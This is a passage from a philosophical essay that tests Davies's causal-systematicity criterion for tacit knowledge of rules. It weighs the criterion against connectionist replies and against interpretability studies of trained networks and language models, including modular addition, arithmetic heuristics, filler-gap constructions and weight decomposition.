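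Chater and Oaksford also describe how networks apply rules by degrees. An input that blends two learned inputs tends to produce a blend of the two outputs. This is compatible with separate rules. Suppose the predicate in our grid is halfway between "F" and "G", with the pattern (1.5, 0.5). The total at the output unit for baldness is then 0.5, halfway between 1 and 0. A single mechanism produces both this intermediate response and the full one.

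### A constant projection or none

The total that the output unit computes is an example of a projection. To get a projection of a pattern, we multiply each unit's activity by a fixed number and add the results, which gives a single measurement of the whole pattern. This allows us to state the dispute as a dilemma about all the sentences that contain "F":

- Some projection has the same value in all of them and a different value elsewhere, and the network's later processing depends on it. That projection is then a syntactic property by Davies's own definition, and he can't use the variation in the patterns to deny that the network has a rule for "F".
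- No projection, or other property of the patterns, does this. His objection then stands, however many sentences the network gets right.

We can't tell which is the case from the patterns alone. The two patterns for "F" in the last section gave the output unit different totals only because its three weights were unequal. If all three were 0.5, the total would be 0.65 both times. Smolensky's dimension shift gives us a reason to expect varying patterns but no information about the weights that lead out of them.

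The first half of the dilemma needs a restriction, or it would be too easy for connectionists. In any network that answers correctly, the output unit for baldness is on for every sentence with "F". This is a constant property that even a look-up table has, but it appears only once the network has settled its answer. In Evans's theory, the axiom for "F" combines with the axiom for a name, so the corresponding property should be present before the network combines the predicate with the name. This requirement is vague for a network that processes both words together through many layers, and I expect disagreement about cases in which ten different routes converge halfway through.

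Real measurements are also unlikely to be perfectly constant. If a projection varied between 0.98 and 1.02 across the sentences with "F", Davies's strict claim would still hold, but it would be much less interesting than if nothing in the network were even roughly constant.

Neither side can settle this by argument, because both kinds of network are possible. Smolensky chose the patterns that make his recoveries exact, but nobody chooses the patterns in ordinary training. McCoy (2025) presents the hypothesis that trained networks arrive at something like tensor products anyway. The way to test this is to fit a tensor product to the patterns a trained network uses.

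## Is Davies's standard the right one?

If researchers examined a trained network and found no constant property for each rule, it would fail Davies's requirement. Some connectionists would accept this finding but reply that it matters little, because rules were only meant to describe networks approximately.

### Rules as an approximation

Smolensky holds that rules describe a network approximately, as Newtonian mechanics describes the physical world. Engineers still design bridges with Newton's laws, although deeper theories now explain why those laws work so well at ordinary speeds and sizes. Similarly, a psychologist can use rules to predict much of what a network does, but the exact laws are about units and weights.

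The comparison draws on Smolensky's view that networks work by satisfying soft constraints. A soft constraint is a preference that other preferences can outweigh, whereas a hard rule applies without exception. He thinks that hard rules can describe the competence of a network that satisfies many soft constraints at once, although the network's performance will typically deviate from those rules.

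Suppose the unit for the "b" sound in a reading network receives a signal of 5 whenever a string begins with "b", and each of the two letters after it adds something between −1 and 1. The network makes the sound if the total is above zero. In good light the total is between 3 and 7, so the network makes the sound for all 25 strings that begin with "b" and seems to follow a hard rule. In dim light the signal from the first letter falls to 1. The total then ranges from −1 to 3, and the network fails on strings whose other two letters together add −1 or less.

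In this example, however, the connection from the letter "b" is a common cause of all 25 responses. Soft constraints are therefore compatible with tacit knowledge in Davies's sense, since a single mechanism can produce a preference that is sometimes overridden. Concluding that a network lacks tacit knowledge also requires Smolensky's other claim, that the pattern for a concept varies with its context.

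Clark, in *Connectionism, competence, and explanation*, discusses the reply in terms of competence models, which describe the abstract structure of a solution to a problem. Such a model can be much more detailed than a mapping from inputs to outputs, but it doesn't specify which of several algorithms the system uses. According to Clark, classical cognitive scientists expect the actual processing to depend on explicit or tacit knowledge of the competence theory. On the "Newtonian" account, which he attributes to Smolensky, the theory describes an idealised subset of the network's behaviour but doesn't explain it, because the network does not embody the theory.

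Davies can accept all of this, because the Newtonian account agrees with his conclusion that the network's behaviour does not come from tacit knowledge of the rules. The remaining dispute is over how much that conclusion matters, and the comparison with physics could support either side. In general relativity, no gravitational force pulls on the planets, yet Newton's laws, which posit one, predict their orbits very accurately. If rules are like that force, psychologists can make good predictions with them although nothing in the network corresponds to them. A billiard ball, by contrast, consists of particles that obey quantum mechanics rather than Newton's laws, but the ball still exists and still moves other balls. If rules are like billiard balls, something in the network plays roughly the causal role of each rule. To find out which comparison is better, we would have to look for causes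 inside the network, as Davies recommends.

Clark contrasts the Newtonian account with a "rogue" one, in which there are two systems, or two aspects of a single system, and one of them does embody the knowledge in the competence theory. For example, a reader might have a fast process that pronounces familiar words by their similarity to other words, and a slow process that sounds out letters by rule. Smolensky's remarks about learning suggest how someone could come to have both. He points out that beginners can perform a task by following rules stated in language, and gain experience that way. The experience could then train a second process that doesn't use the rules.

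Davies's requirement applies unchanged to the rogue case. If the slow process has one cause behind all 25 "b" strings, the reader tacitly knows the rule for "b". But her knowledge explains only what the slow process produces, so it plays no part when the fast process reads "bat" aloud. A reader could therefore know a theory that fits everything she says, even though the states that embody the theory cause only a small part of what she says.

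### Networks and look-up tables

Schröder (1998), in *Knowledge of Rules, Causal Systematicity, and the Language of Thought*, objects that Davies's criterion puts distributed networks in the same class as look-up tables. A table has a separate entry for each string, so nothing in it is a common cause for the strings that begin with "b". If Davies is right about typical networks, they have no such cause either, so by his criterion neither system tacitly knows the fifteen letter-sound rules.

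Schröder understandably finds this counterintuitive. Correcting a table's entry for "bat" leaves its entry for "bad" unchanged, but retraining a network on "bat" will usually affect its output for "bad" as well. A network also often gets new strings right, while a table has no output for a string without an entry.

Davies also needs a condition for knowing only the list of 125 pronunciations. Part of this condition is that the system lacks common causes corresponding to the letters. If that were the whole condition, a distributed network would count as knowing the list, even though it has no separate item for any string. Davies can avoid this result by returning to Evans's requirement of a separate state for each axiom. The table has 125 separate states and the network does not, so the table would know the list and the network would know neither theory.

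This classification is consistent, but it leaves open what the network has instead of tacit knowledge. Davies could answer that a test for one property need not sort everything that lacks it. Whales and bicycles both fail the test for being a fish, but that does not make them alike. This answer is less convincing because the difference between networks and tables does involve rules. A network tends to treat strings alike when they share letters, which is a large part of why rules describe it so well. Davies's concession that networks may know rules approximately already separates them from tables, whose internal causes do not even approximate the rules.

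Schröder proposes a modified version of causal systematicity to distinguish the two. He connects it with the idea that a single categorical base, the underlying make-up that gives a thing its dispositions, can have several dispositions. For example, the same freely moving electrons make copper a good conductor of both electricity and heat. By analogy, one set of weights could be the base of fifteen dispositions, one for each letter-sound rule, whereas a look-up table has 125 separate bases.

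A shared base can't be enough on its own, though. Suppose someone trains a network on the same 125 strings but gives each a pronunciation picked at random. A large enough network will learn them all and store them in one set of weights. It will then have 125 dispositions with a single base, although there are no rules for it to know. We would still have to ask Davies's question, whether a network treats the "b" strings alike because of something they share. The comparison with copper explains how a network could have many rules without a part for each, but we need another way to determine which rules, if any, it has.

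### Rules that are real without being causes

Schröder also separates the question of whether a single rule causes anything from the question of whether it is psychologically real, which Davies treats together. He suggests that implicit rules might be real without being causes.

When a wine glass falls and breaks, the impact and the glass's molecular structure cause the break. That structure is the categorical base of the glass's fragility. Some philosophers infer that fragility itself causes nothing, since the impact and the molecular structure are enough to cause the break. The glass is still fragile, and anyone packing it should take that into account. Similarly, someone might really have the rule for an initial "b" even though the only cause of her pronunciation is a large underlying state that is also the base of her other rules.

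Johnson and Lepore (2004) describe a distinction drawn by the philosopher Alexander George. A speaker's grammar is what she represents, her "psychogrammar" is her state of representing it, and her "physiogrammar", if she has one, is the physical state that realises the psychogrammar. On this picture, a correct theory of the grammar does not favour any one theory of the psychogrammar, and a correct theory of the psychogrammar does not favour any one theory of the physiogrammar. If knowledge of language helps to cause behaviour, the psychogrammar is the part that belongs in the causal explanation. A rule could therefore be part of what a speaker knows without being a separate cause of what she does.

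*Representations without Rules, Connectionism and the Syntactic Argument* presents the opposing view, that to claim a rule governs a system is to claim that the rule is involved in the system's causal operation. This is close to Quine's remark that guiding is a matter of cause and effect. The view allows rules with exceptions, because the paper also discusses a position on which soft laws govern mental processing.

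If we no longer require each rule to have its own cause, we need another answer to Quine's question of what makes one set of rules the speaker's own. The answer might be the pattern of her dispositions. If a reader revises her pronunciations as Syst does, the letter rules describe her better than a list would, whether or not each rule has a separate cause.

This answer has trouble with the speaker whose memory grid has a device that copies each correction along the row, because she revises exactly as if she had one rule for "a". Anyone who thinks rules can be real without being causes must either credit her with the rule or explain what she lacks. They can't use Davies's explanation, which is that she lacks a common cause.

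The 1998 dissertation *Rules and Representations in the Classicism-Connectionism Debate* argues that connectionist networks can have explicit rules but cannot implement tacit ones. Many writers had suggested instead that networks differ from classical systems because they lack explicit rules. Touretzky and Hinton's network, which they designed to interpret if-then rules, supports the dissertation's claim about explicit rules.

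The second claim resembles Davies's conclusion but is stronger, since his objection is only about typical networks. If "tacit rule" had Davies's meaning, the reading network with one weight for each letter-sound rule would be a counterexample. But the dissertation has its own definition of the term, so a network could meet Davies's standard and still fail the dissertation's. The dissertation also includes an argument that some networks do not implement classical systems and can process information in ways that classical systems cannot, so it is not a case against connectionism.

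### From common causes to a language of thought

Davies also used causal systematicity in a more ambitious argument that anyone who thinks at all has a language of thought. In an example from *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, a mental word for whales and another for mammals can form a mental sentence meaning that whales are mammals. The language of thought need not be a natural language such as English. *Language, thought and the language of thought (Aunty's own argument revisited)* (Davies 1998) treats thinking in a natural language as a separate hypothesis.

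Fodor, one of the main defenders of the language of thought, had invented a conservative character called Aunty, who would sooner accept connectionism than his hypothesis. Davies wrote an argument that she could accept. He recalls in *Aunty's Argument and Armchair Knowledge* (2004) that his version of Aunty has some sympathy with the later Wittgenstein but is fundamentally a neo-Fregean, which means roughly that she regards thoughts as structured, with concepts as their parts. Davies considers her argument "relatively non-empirical" because it starts from what it is to be a thinker and not from experiments.

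The version in Davies's *Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought* (1991) draws on the common-sense scheme of thoughts, concepts and inference. It relies on the claim Egan disputed, that a single internal state underlies a thinker's inferences about bachelors, whether they concern Oscar, Elmer or anyone else. If so, thought is causally systematic, and the inner representations of the various bachelor thoughts must share a syntactic property that engages this state. The same holds for other concepts, so thoughts have the syntactic structure that the language of thought hypothesis requires.

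Davies describes the conflict with connectionism as a prima facie tension, which leaves open whether it can be resolved. Because his argument is largely non-empirical, it also has the odd consequence that a philosopher could apparently learn something about how her mind works, and perhaps her brain, without examining either.

Schröder charges that Davies's argument for the causal systematicity of thought begs the question. The disputed claim is that one state lies behind all the inferences about bachelors, and Davies can offer some support for it. A woman might memorise, for each of a thousand acquaintances, that if he is a bachelor then he is unmarried, with a separate state for each man. Most of us would hesitate to say that she has the concept of a bachelor. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block used a similar case against the view that intelligence is just a matter of behaviour. He described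 a machine that converses sensibly by looking up stored replies, and argued that it would not be intelligent.

These cases count against lists, but a distributed network isn't a list. It would handle the thoughts about Oscar and Elmer through similar and overlapping processes, and we can learn little about such processes from the intuition about the woman with a thousand memories. Davies can get from "not a list" to "a single state" only by assuming that anything less than an exact common cause is no better than a list, which a connectionist denies. Schröder's charge therefore seems fair. But the structural objection survives it, because in that objection Davies applies an account of tacit knowledge and makes no claim about what every thinker must be like.

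Schröder also argues that Davies's notion of a syntactic property is too weak to yield a language of thought, at least for the states that serve as inputs. Suppose a reading machine receives each three-letter string as a voltage. Each of the 25 strings that begin with "b" has its own voltage between 1 and 2 volts, and all other strings have higher voltages. A single detector responds to any voltage between 1 and 2 volts and triggers the "b" sound. Being in that range meets all three of Fodor's conditions, so the machine has a syntactic property in Davies's sense and a common cause for all 25 responses. But 1.4 volts does not contain one part that means "b" and another that means "at", so it lacks the structure of a sentence made of words.

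Davies could reply that "language of thought" is only a name for syntactic structure in his sense. Some defenders of the hypothesis require more than that. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* presents the hypothesis as the claim that mental symbols can be syntactically complex, and treats what makes a symbol complex as a very difficult question.

The weak notion also reduces the supposed tension with connectionism. A common cause guarantees only a shared property of the weak kind, such as the voltage range. Connectionists who reject a language of thought because they reject sentence-like symbols can still accept such a property. A tension remains only if networks lack even this kind of property, and a distributed network can have it, as the tensor products in the last section showed.

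### Can a system know a theory to some degree?

Both the comparison with look-up tables and the argument about bachelors raise problems for Davies because he has no place for systems between Syst and List. One solution is to treat causal systematicity as a matter of degree. Clark and Toribio (1994), in *Doing without representing?*, made a similar proposal about representation. Some researchers had argued that intelligent behaviour doesn't depend on internal representations. Clark and Toribio replied that the choice between having and lacking them was too crude, and preferred to recognise "a rich continuum of degrees and types of representationality".

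The following measure of systematicity is an illustration with invented figures, and none of these philosophers proposed it. Suppose we try to disable a system's rule for an initial "b" and then test the system on all 125 strings. A perfect intervention would change its responses to the 25 strings that begin with "b" and to none of the other 100.

| Intervention | "b" strings that change | Other strings that stay the same |
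|---|---|---|
| Delete Syst's rule for "b" | 25 of 25 (100%) | 100 of 100 (100%) |
| Alter a pattern in a distributed network | 22 of 25 (88%) | 96 of 100 (96%) |
| Delete one entry from a look-up table | 1 of 25 (4%) | 100 of 100 (100%) |
| Switch the system off | 25 of 25 (100%) | 0 of 100 (0%) |

We need both columns because an intervention can score well on either one for a bad reason. We can combine them by subtracting the percentage of other strings that change from the percentage of "b" strings that change. Syst then scores 100, the network 84, the table 4 and the switched-off system 0. This gives Schröder the distinction he wanted, and the network is much closer to Syst than to the table.

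The measure is too easy to cheat, because someone could delete all 25 of the table's "b" entries at once and score 100. To prevent this, we could choose the intervention by studying only ten of the "b" strings and then score it on the other fifteen. For the table, the intervention would delete ten entries and change none of the other fifteen. An intervention on a real common factor should affect all fifteen.

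Deletion also has the weakness that Davies found in patterns of loss, since cutting the nutrient supply to a row of memory cells can remove exactly the expected set of responses. A better intervention would try to replace the "b" sound with a "d" sound. We would count a string as changed only if the new sound appeared and the rest of the pronunciation stayed the same.

Even with these repairs, a graded test gives up some of what made Davies's standard attractive. It has no natural threshold, so it is unclear whether a score of 84 is enough for tacit knowledge. It also makes it harder to say which theory a system knows. A rival theory of reading might have 25 rules for the first two letters together and five for the last letter. If another intervention on the same network changed all five strings that begin with "ba", along with five of the other 120, it would score about 96, higher than the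 score for "b". The network would then partly fit both theories, and Quine could ask again why we should credit it with either. By Davies's strict standard, neither result would show that the network knows a rule, because neither intervention has found an exact common cause.

A single score also doesn't show why there are exceptions. The three "b" strings that did not change might be common words for which the network has separate memories, while one mechanism handles the other 22. That would be a small version of Clark's rogue account, and the network would strictly have a rule with three exceptions. Alternatively, the process that produces the "b" sound might vary a little from string to string, with the largest variation in the three exceptions. No group of strings would then have an exact common cause, but the network's score would still be 84.

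## Do trained networks contain one mechanism per rule?

Only experiments can show whether training tends to produce a common cause for each rule. For the first decade, researchers mostly tested this by giving networks new words and counting their mistakes.

### Past tenses and invented words

In 1986, David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a network to convert the sound of an English verb into the sound of its past tense. The same connections handled regular verbs, which add "-ed", and exceptions such as "went". The network learned its 420 training verbs well. Two years later, Steven Pinker and Alan Prince pointed out that it failed on about a third of the regular verbs it hadn't been trained on, and that some of its errors were bizarre, such as "membled" for "mail". They argued that the regular rule applies to any verb stem, however it sounds, while the network had learned only which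 sounds tend to go together. Davies appealed to their critique in 1989.

Networks that read aloud had a similar history. NETtalk, which Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg described in 1987, got about 95 per cent of the sounds right in its training text and 78 per cent in a new passage. Mark Seidenberg and McClelland's 1989 network learned nearly all of its 2,897 one-syllable words, but critics found that it correctly pronounced only 50 to 60 per cent of invented words, on which skilled readers score around 90. In 1996, Plaut, McClelland and two colleagues closed most of the gap. On invented words whose endings rhyme in all real words, their network scored 98 per cent and people scored 94. For words like "heaf", which could rhyme with "leaf" or "deaf", the network gave the regular pronunciation 72 per cent of the time and people did so 78 per cent of the time.

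Much of the improvement came from the input. In the 1989 network, a letter's pattern depended on the letters on either side of it, so learning about "b" in one word was little help with "b" in another. The 1996 network had one unit for each letter or letter group in each part of the syllable, so a "b" at the start of a syllable activated the same unit in every word. Davies thinks a rule requires this kind of constancy, and it evidently helped. But the designers built it into the input, and the scores don't show whether the hidden units preserved it. A network can score well through similarity alone, and one that has the rules can still score badly if its inputs obscure what the words have in common.

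### One skull from two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that behave almost identically on every possible input. Each network draws a picture of a skull one point at a time, taking a point's coordinates and its distance from the centre and outputting the point's colour. The finished picture therefore shows everything the network does. We can also picture what a hidden unit contributes by colouring each point according to how active the unit is there.

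The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors looked at 15 pictures at a time and chose the parents of the next generation. Nobody had set a skull as the goal. Kumar and colleagues gave the second network the same layout of units, started it with random weights and trained it in the ordinary way to reproduce the finished skull.

In the bred network, the hidden units' pictures become symmetrical in early layers and mostly stay so. Changing one weight alters the mouth's height, and changing another makes the skull wink. The trained network shows no such symmetry before its output layer, and changing a weight distorts the skull in lopsided ways. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation fractured, because several disconnected mechanisms do a job that one could do, and entangled, because mechanisms for unrelated things interfere with one another. By Davies's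 standard, the bred network is a good candidate for tacit knowledge of the rule that one side of the skull mirrors the other, while the trained network merely conforms to that rule.

This clearly demonstrates that a network's behaviour doesn't settle whether it contains one mechanism per rule. It is weaker evidence about what training usually does, because a network that only has to draw one skull can do so without learning that skulls are symmetrical. Kumar and colleagues allow that training on many skulls might produce a unified mechanism or just more fractures.

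Their evidence about language models is mostly behavioural. In all three trials, GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but it always got ten instead of nine for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. They take this as clear evidence that it used different algorithms for stationery and poultry. I'm not convinced, since a single adding mechanism would also fail if it received a poorer signal from the poultry sentence. GPT-4 no longer makes the mistake, but they concede that this doesn't show whether its mechanism is unified.

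### What happens inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that dates from 2017. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) study a small one that makes a convenient example. The model divides text into tokens, which are words, parts of words, numbers or punctuation marks. For each of its 50,277 possible tokens, it has an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that it learned in training and that is the same wherever the token occurs. The model then keeps a running list of 768 numbers for each position in the text, and each of its four layers adds to those numbers.

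A layer has two parts. The first is attention, which moves information between positions. At each position the model computes a "query" and compares it with a "key" from that position and from every earlier one. The better a key matches, the more information the model copies from that key's position. After "The keys that the man lost", for example, attention could bring forward the information that "keys" is plural, so that the model predicts "are" rather than "is". Each layer of this model has six attention heads, which make these comparisons in parallel with different weights.

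The second part is a feed-forward layer, which works on one position at a time. It has 3,072 hidden units, much like those described earlier. Each responds to some pattern in the 768 numbers and, when active, adds its own pattern to them. After the last layer, the model converts the numbers at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

So a transformer begins with the constant patterns Davies wants, but attention changes them. The numbers at any position then also reflect what came before, as Smolensky's account of context would lead us to expect. The question is whether later layers use some property that survives this change.

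### Swapping internal states

Researchers can test what an internal state does by running a network on two inputs and replacing a state in one run with the corresponding state from the other. Suppose a reading network receives "bat", and we replace one of its states with the corresponding state from a string beginning with "d". If the network now outputs "dat", the state carried information about the first letter. We have evidence of one shared cause if the same change also turns "bed" into "ded" and works for the other strings that begin with "b", but not if every string needs a different change.

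A whole state carries much more than the first letter, so a finer method changes only one projection of it. Let *b* be the state we want to alter, *s* the state we are borrowing from, and *a* a direction of length 1. The new state is

*b* + (*s*·*a* − *b*·*a*)*a*

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If *b* is (1, 2), *s* is (3, 1) and *a* is (0.6, 0.8), the projections of *b* and *s* are 2.2 and 2.6. We therefore add 0.4 times *a* to *b*, which gives (1.24, 2.32). Its projection is now 2.6, like that of *s*, and everything at right angles to *a* is as it was in *b*.

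Researchers don't know the right direction in advance, so they can use training to search for one for which the swap has the predicted effect, while keeping the network's own weights fixed. This method is called distributed alignment search. To test for a shared cause, they can find the direction with one set of inputs and try it on another.

### The same addition learned twice

Another approach is to look for the weights that a particular ability needs. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, trained networks to do two additions, *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, keeping only the last two digits of each answer. They then froze the weights and trained a mask, which sets which weights to keep and which to remove. They trained it to keep few weights while still getting *a* + *b* right, so it kept roughly the weights needed for that sum.

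They did this with an ordinary layered network and with a recurrent one. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Weights left in place | Layered: *a* + *b* | Layered: *c* + *d* | Recurrent: *a* + *b* | Recurrent: *c* + *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those the mask kept for *a* + *b* | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| Only those it removed | 20 | 94 | 2 | 100 |

Guessing would give 1 per cent accuracy. The networks had learned addition twice, in largely separate weights, although both sums follow the same rule. The layered network received the two pairs at different times, so it could have used the same mechanism for both.

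On Davies's account, such a network may know a theory with a separate rule of addition for each pair, but not one with a single rule for both. Csordás and colleagues suggest that sharing one adder is hard to learn because the network would have to bring both pairs to it in the same form and then send the answers to different places. Transformers have some advantage because they apply the same weights at every position.

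That advantage isn't always enough. The researchers also trained a recurrent network and a transformer to translate commands such as "jump twice" into "JUMP JUMP", with every kind of combination included in the training. They then trained a mask on a restricted set of commands, in which "jump" appeared only on its own while other verbs appeared in combinations. If one mechanism handled "jump" and another handled "twice", the mask would have to keep both, and "jump twice" should still work. But performance on the combinations with "jump" fell sharply. In the recurrent network, the mask had removed almost half of the output layer's weights for the jumping action.

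Csordás and colleagues conclude that the networks had weights for particular combinations of words, which is case-by-case processing. I think the double addition result is stronger. A mask that only has to preserve "jump" on its own might rely on a shortcut that the full network doesn't normally use, but in double addition the removed weights could do the other sum almost perfectly by themselves.

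### Adding on a clock and adding by heuristics

A network with only one job can come much closer to having one mechanism for a rule. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a small transformer trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. They found that the network represents numbers as angles. On the clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150 degrees. Together they make 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60 degrees, the position of 2. The network does the equivalent with sines and cosines, using identities such as

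cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

The network uses several such clocks at once, each with a hand that moves by a different angle per step, and combines their results. But every clock contributes to every sum, so all the network's additions have causes in common.

General-purpose language models, which learn much besides arithmetic, seem to add differently. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four of them, mainly the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. This model treats any whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so "226 − 68 =" has four tokens. To find the parts of the model involved in arithmetic, they ran it on this problem but replaced the output of one attention head or feed-forward layer with its output for another problem, such as "21 + 17 =". They then measured how much the replacement raised the probability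 of 38 and lowered that of 158.

A few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the final position, where feed-forward layers in the second half of the model produced the answer. Together with the other identified parts, these heads and layers accounted for an average of 96 per cent of the model's performance, measured using the score it gave the correct answer. In the later feed-forward layers, about 200 units per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to produce the answer.

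Many of these units responded to a recognisable pattern in the problem. One was active for subtractions whose answer lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded when a particular number in the problem was even, or fell within a certain range. No such unit can find the answer alone, but the network adds their effects together. Suppose one unit raises the scores of answers from 150 to 180 and another raises the scores of answers ending in 8. Only 158, 168 and 178 are raised by both, and a few more units could single out 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They assigned 91 per cent of the most important units to at least one type of heuristic.

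They also tested whether the heuristics cause the answers by switching off all the units of one type. Accuracy on the problems that the heuristic covers fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it generally fell less on other problems. Switching off units of several types that applied to the same problem reduced accuracy much more. We should expect this if each heuristic contributes a little and the others can partly make up for its loss.

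These results count against a single mechanism for subtraction, but they don't imply that the model is a look-up table. The unit for answers between 150 and 180 helps with many different problems, so it is a common cause of the kind Davies describes, though its rule isn't one taught in arithmetic. We could say that the model has something like tacit knowledge of a theory made of hundreds of such rules, but not of the ordinary theory of arithmetic. Even that overstates how well the model fits such a theory, because many units failed to respond to some of the problems that their heuristic should cover.

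Evidence from at least one model suggests that the heuristics are not a stage on the way to a proper algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues examined saved versions of Pythia-6.9B, an open model, from step 23,000 of its training to step 143,000, and found that heuristics accounted for most of its arithmetic throughout. The researchers warn that they defined the types of heuristic themselves, and that a model that reads numbers one digit at a time might learn something closer to the method children learn at school.

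### Do questions and relative clauses share a mechanism?

Grammar is a better test of Davies's claim than arithmetic, because his account grew out of a dispute about grammar. In "I know who the man liked", "who" is understood as the object of "liked", although it comes before the verb. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place after "liked" the gap. The same relation occurs in relative clauses ("the boy who the man liked") and in clefts ("It was the boy that the man liked"). Many theories derive all three constructions partly from shared principles, so if a speaker tacitly knows such a theory, the way the speaker processes these constructions should have a shared cause.

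In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) searched Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters for a mechanism corresponding to a rule. They used seven constructions and swapped activations between sentences along one direction at a time. "I know who the man liked" is complete, but "I know that the man liked" needs an object such as "him". Swapping along one direction from the first sentence into the second made the model more likely to predict an ending after "liked". The researchers then tested directions learned from some constructions on others. For instance, a direction learned from questions might make the model more likely to predict an ending after "It was clear that the man liked".

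The directions transferred to constructions left out of the training. In single-clause sentences, their effect on these constructions was significantly larger than in either of two control tasks, at every position from the filler onwards. One control was subject-verb agreement, which also links distant words but involves no gap. The other used the same final predictions as the main task, to make sure the directions weren't simply pushing the model towards a full stop.

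But transfer was weaker between sentences about people and sentences about things, even within a single construction, although the usual rules for fillers and gaps do not distinguish the two. Mechanisms from common constructions tended to work for other constructions, and rarer constructions tended to rely on mechanisms from similar common ones. Relative clauses were an exception, because their mechanism did not transfer widely even though they are very common.

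A direction learned from one-clause sentences also worked poorly in parts of two-clause sentences. It had an effect on the first few words, which are the same in both kinds of sentence, but lost most of that effect at the first verb and regained some by the second. If a single rule operated in every clause, we would expect the effect to be steadier.

I would call this a partly shared mechanism, which is more than Davies's argument leads us to expect but less than he requires. The unevenness may mean that the model has several overlapping mechanisms, or that it has one that a single direction captures imperfectly. Boguraev and colleagues ask, "How causally systematic should a syntactic behavior be for it to be rule-like?" They add that human grammar may be fuzzy too, in which case the model's unevenness would not make it different from us. Their sentences were all in English and came from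 templates.

### Taking the weights apart

The experiments on arithmetic and grammar start with a rule or a task and look for its causes. Since 2025, some researchers have tried the reverse, splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms without deciding beforehand what the mechanisms do. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (January 2025), an early example, contrasts this approach with older ways of factoring weights, which cannot separate mechanisms that overlap in the same units or extend over several layers.

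The four-weight network from earlier in this report shows what such a split looks like. We can write its weights as a sum of four components:

| Component | Weights | Word it responds to |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10, 10, 10, 10 | forty |
| Second | 12.5, 12.5, −12.5, −12.5 | fifty |
| Third | 0.75, −0.75, 0.75, −0.75 | three |
| Fourth | 1.75, −1.75, −1.75, 1.75 | seven |
| Sum | 25, 20, −3.5, −1.5 | all four |

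When "forty" arrives, the first component adds 40 to the total and each of the others adds 0. We could delete any or all of the other three without changing the result. Each rule has its own component, although no weight belongs to only one component.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes how a component in a larger network typically reads one projection of the incoming activity and writes one pattern to the outgoing activity. Countless sets of components add up to the same weights, so researchers need further conditions to choose among them. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) lists four conditions in all: the components must add up to the original weights, each input should use as few of them as possible, each should be as simple as possible, and removing any combination of the unused ones must leave the output unchanged. The last condition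 prevents two components from being counted as unused because they cancel each other out, since removing only one of them would change the output.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) counts components as a network's mechanisms if they meet conditions of this kind. This definition can't by itself show that a real network has mechanisms. That depends on how well components that meet the conditions can reproduce the network's behaviour.

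Bushnaq and colleagues attempted this with their small language model of 67 million parameters. They split its 24 main weight matrices into components, of which 9,972 turned out to be in use. On average, the model needed only 205 of these, about 2 per cent, at each position in a text. Many components responded to a recognisable kind of input. For example, two components together detect "it" followed by certain forms of the verb "to be". Components in the attention layers usually extended over several heads, so examining the heads one at a time would have missed them. As a proof of concept, the researchers also edited components by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

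This is the most direct evidence so far that training can produce separable mechanisms in shared weights, but the components reproduce the model's behaviour only loosely. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the components that their method considered necessary for each input, the model's predictions became about as poor as they had been after 12 per cent of its training. The method also fails a hard version of its own test, in which an optimisation procedure searches for the most damaging way to remove supposedly unused components. The average difference from the original predictions, on a scale where 0 means no difference, was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 25 after 160. The researchers argue that a good split need not survive every attack of this kind, though it is hard to say how much failure is acceptable.

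It also isn't clear that the components correspond to rules. A detector for "it is" might be part of a mechanism for a rule of English grammar, or a useful statistical trick that corresponds to no grammatical rule. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) expresses the hope that this line of work will supply a small set of reusable mechanisms, which studies of activity alone have not done. Testing Davies's claim would require checking whether the sentences covered by a single rule share a component that other sentences don't use. The targeted method of *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* looks suitable because it decomposes only the parts of the network needed for a chosen set of inputs.

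### Mappings that can find anything

Any claim that a network follows a particular theory depends on a mapping between the network's states and the parts of the theory. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that the claim becomes trivial if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex. Under certain assumptions, any algorithm for a task can be mapped perfectly onto any network that performs it. The main assumptions are that different inputs always leave the network in different states, and that every possible output is reachable from each layer.

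List, the reader with a separate state for each string, shows how this can happen. We can label each of her states with three letters and define "changing the first letter to *d*" as replacing the state for "bat" with the state for "dat", the state for "bed" with the state for "ded", and so on. Every swap then has exactly the effect that the fifteen letter-sound rules predict. List therefore passes the test without having the rules, because our mapping contains them.

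Sutter and colleagues found the same thing in practice. In one experiment, a language model had to complete sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to". The algorithm they tested has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. With a flexible mapping, swapping this variable had the predicted effect almost every time, even in untrained models with random weights. The method also worked for the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task.

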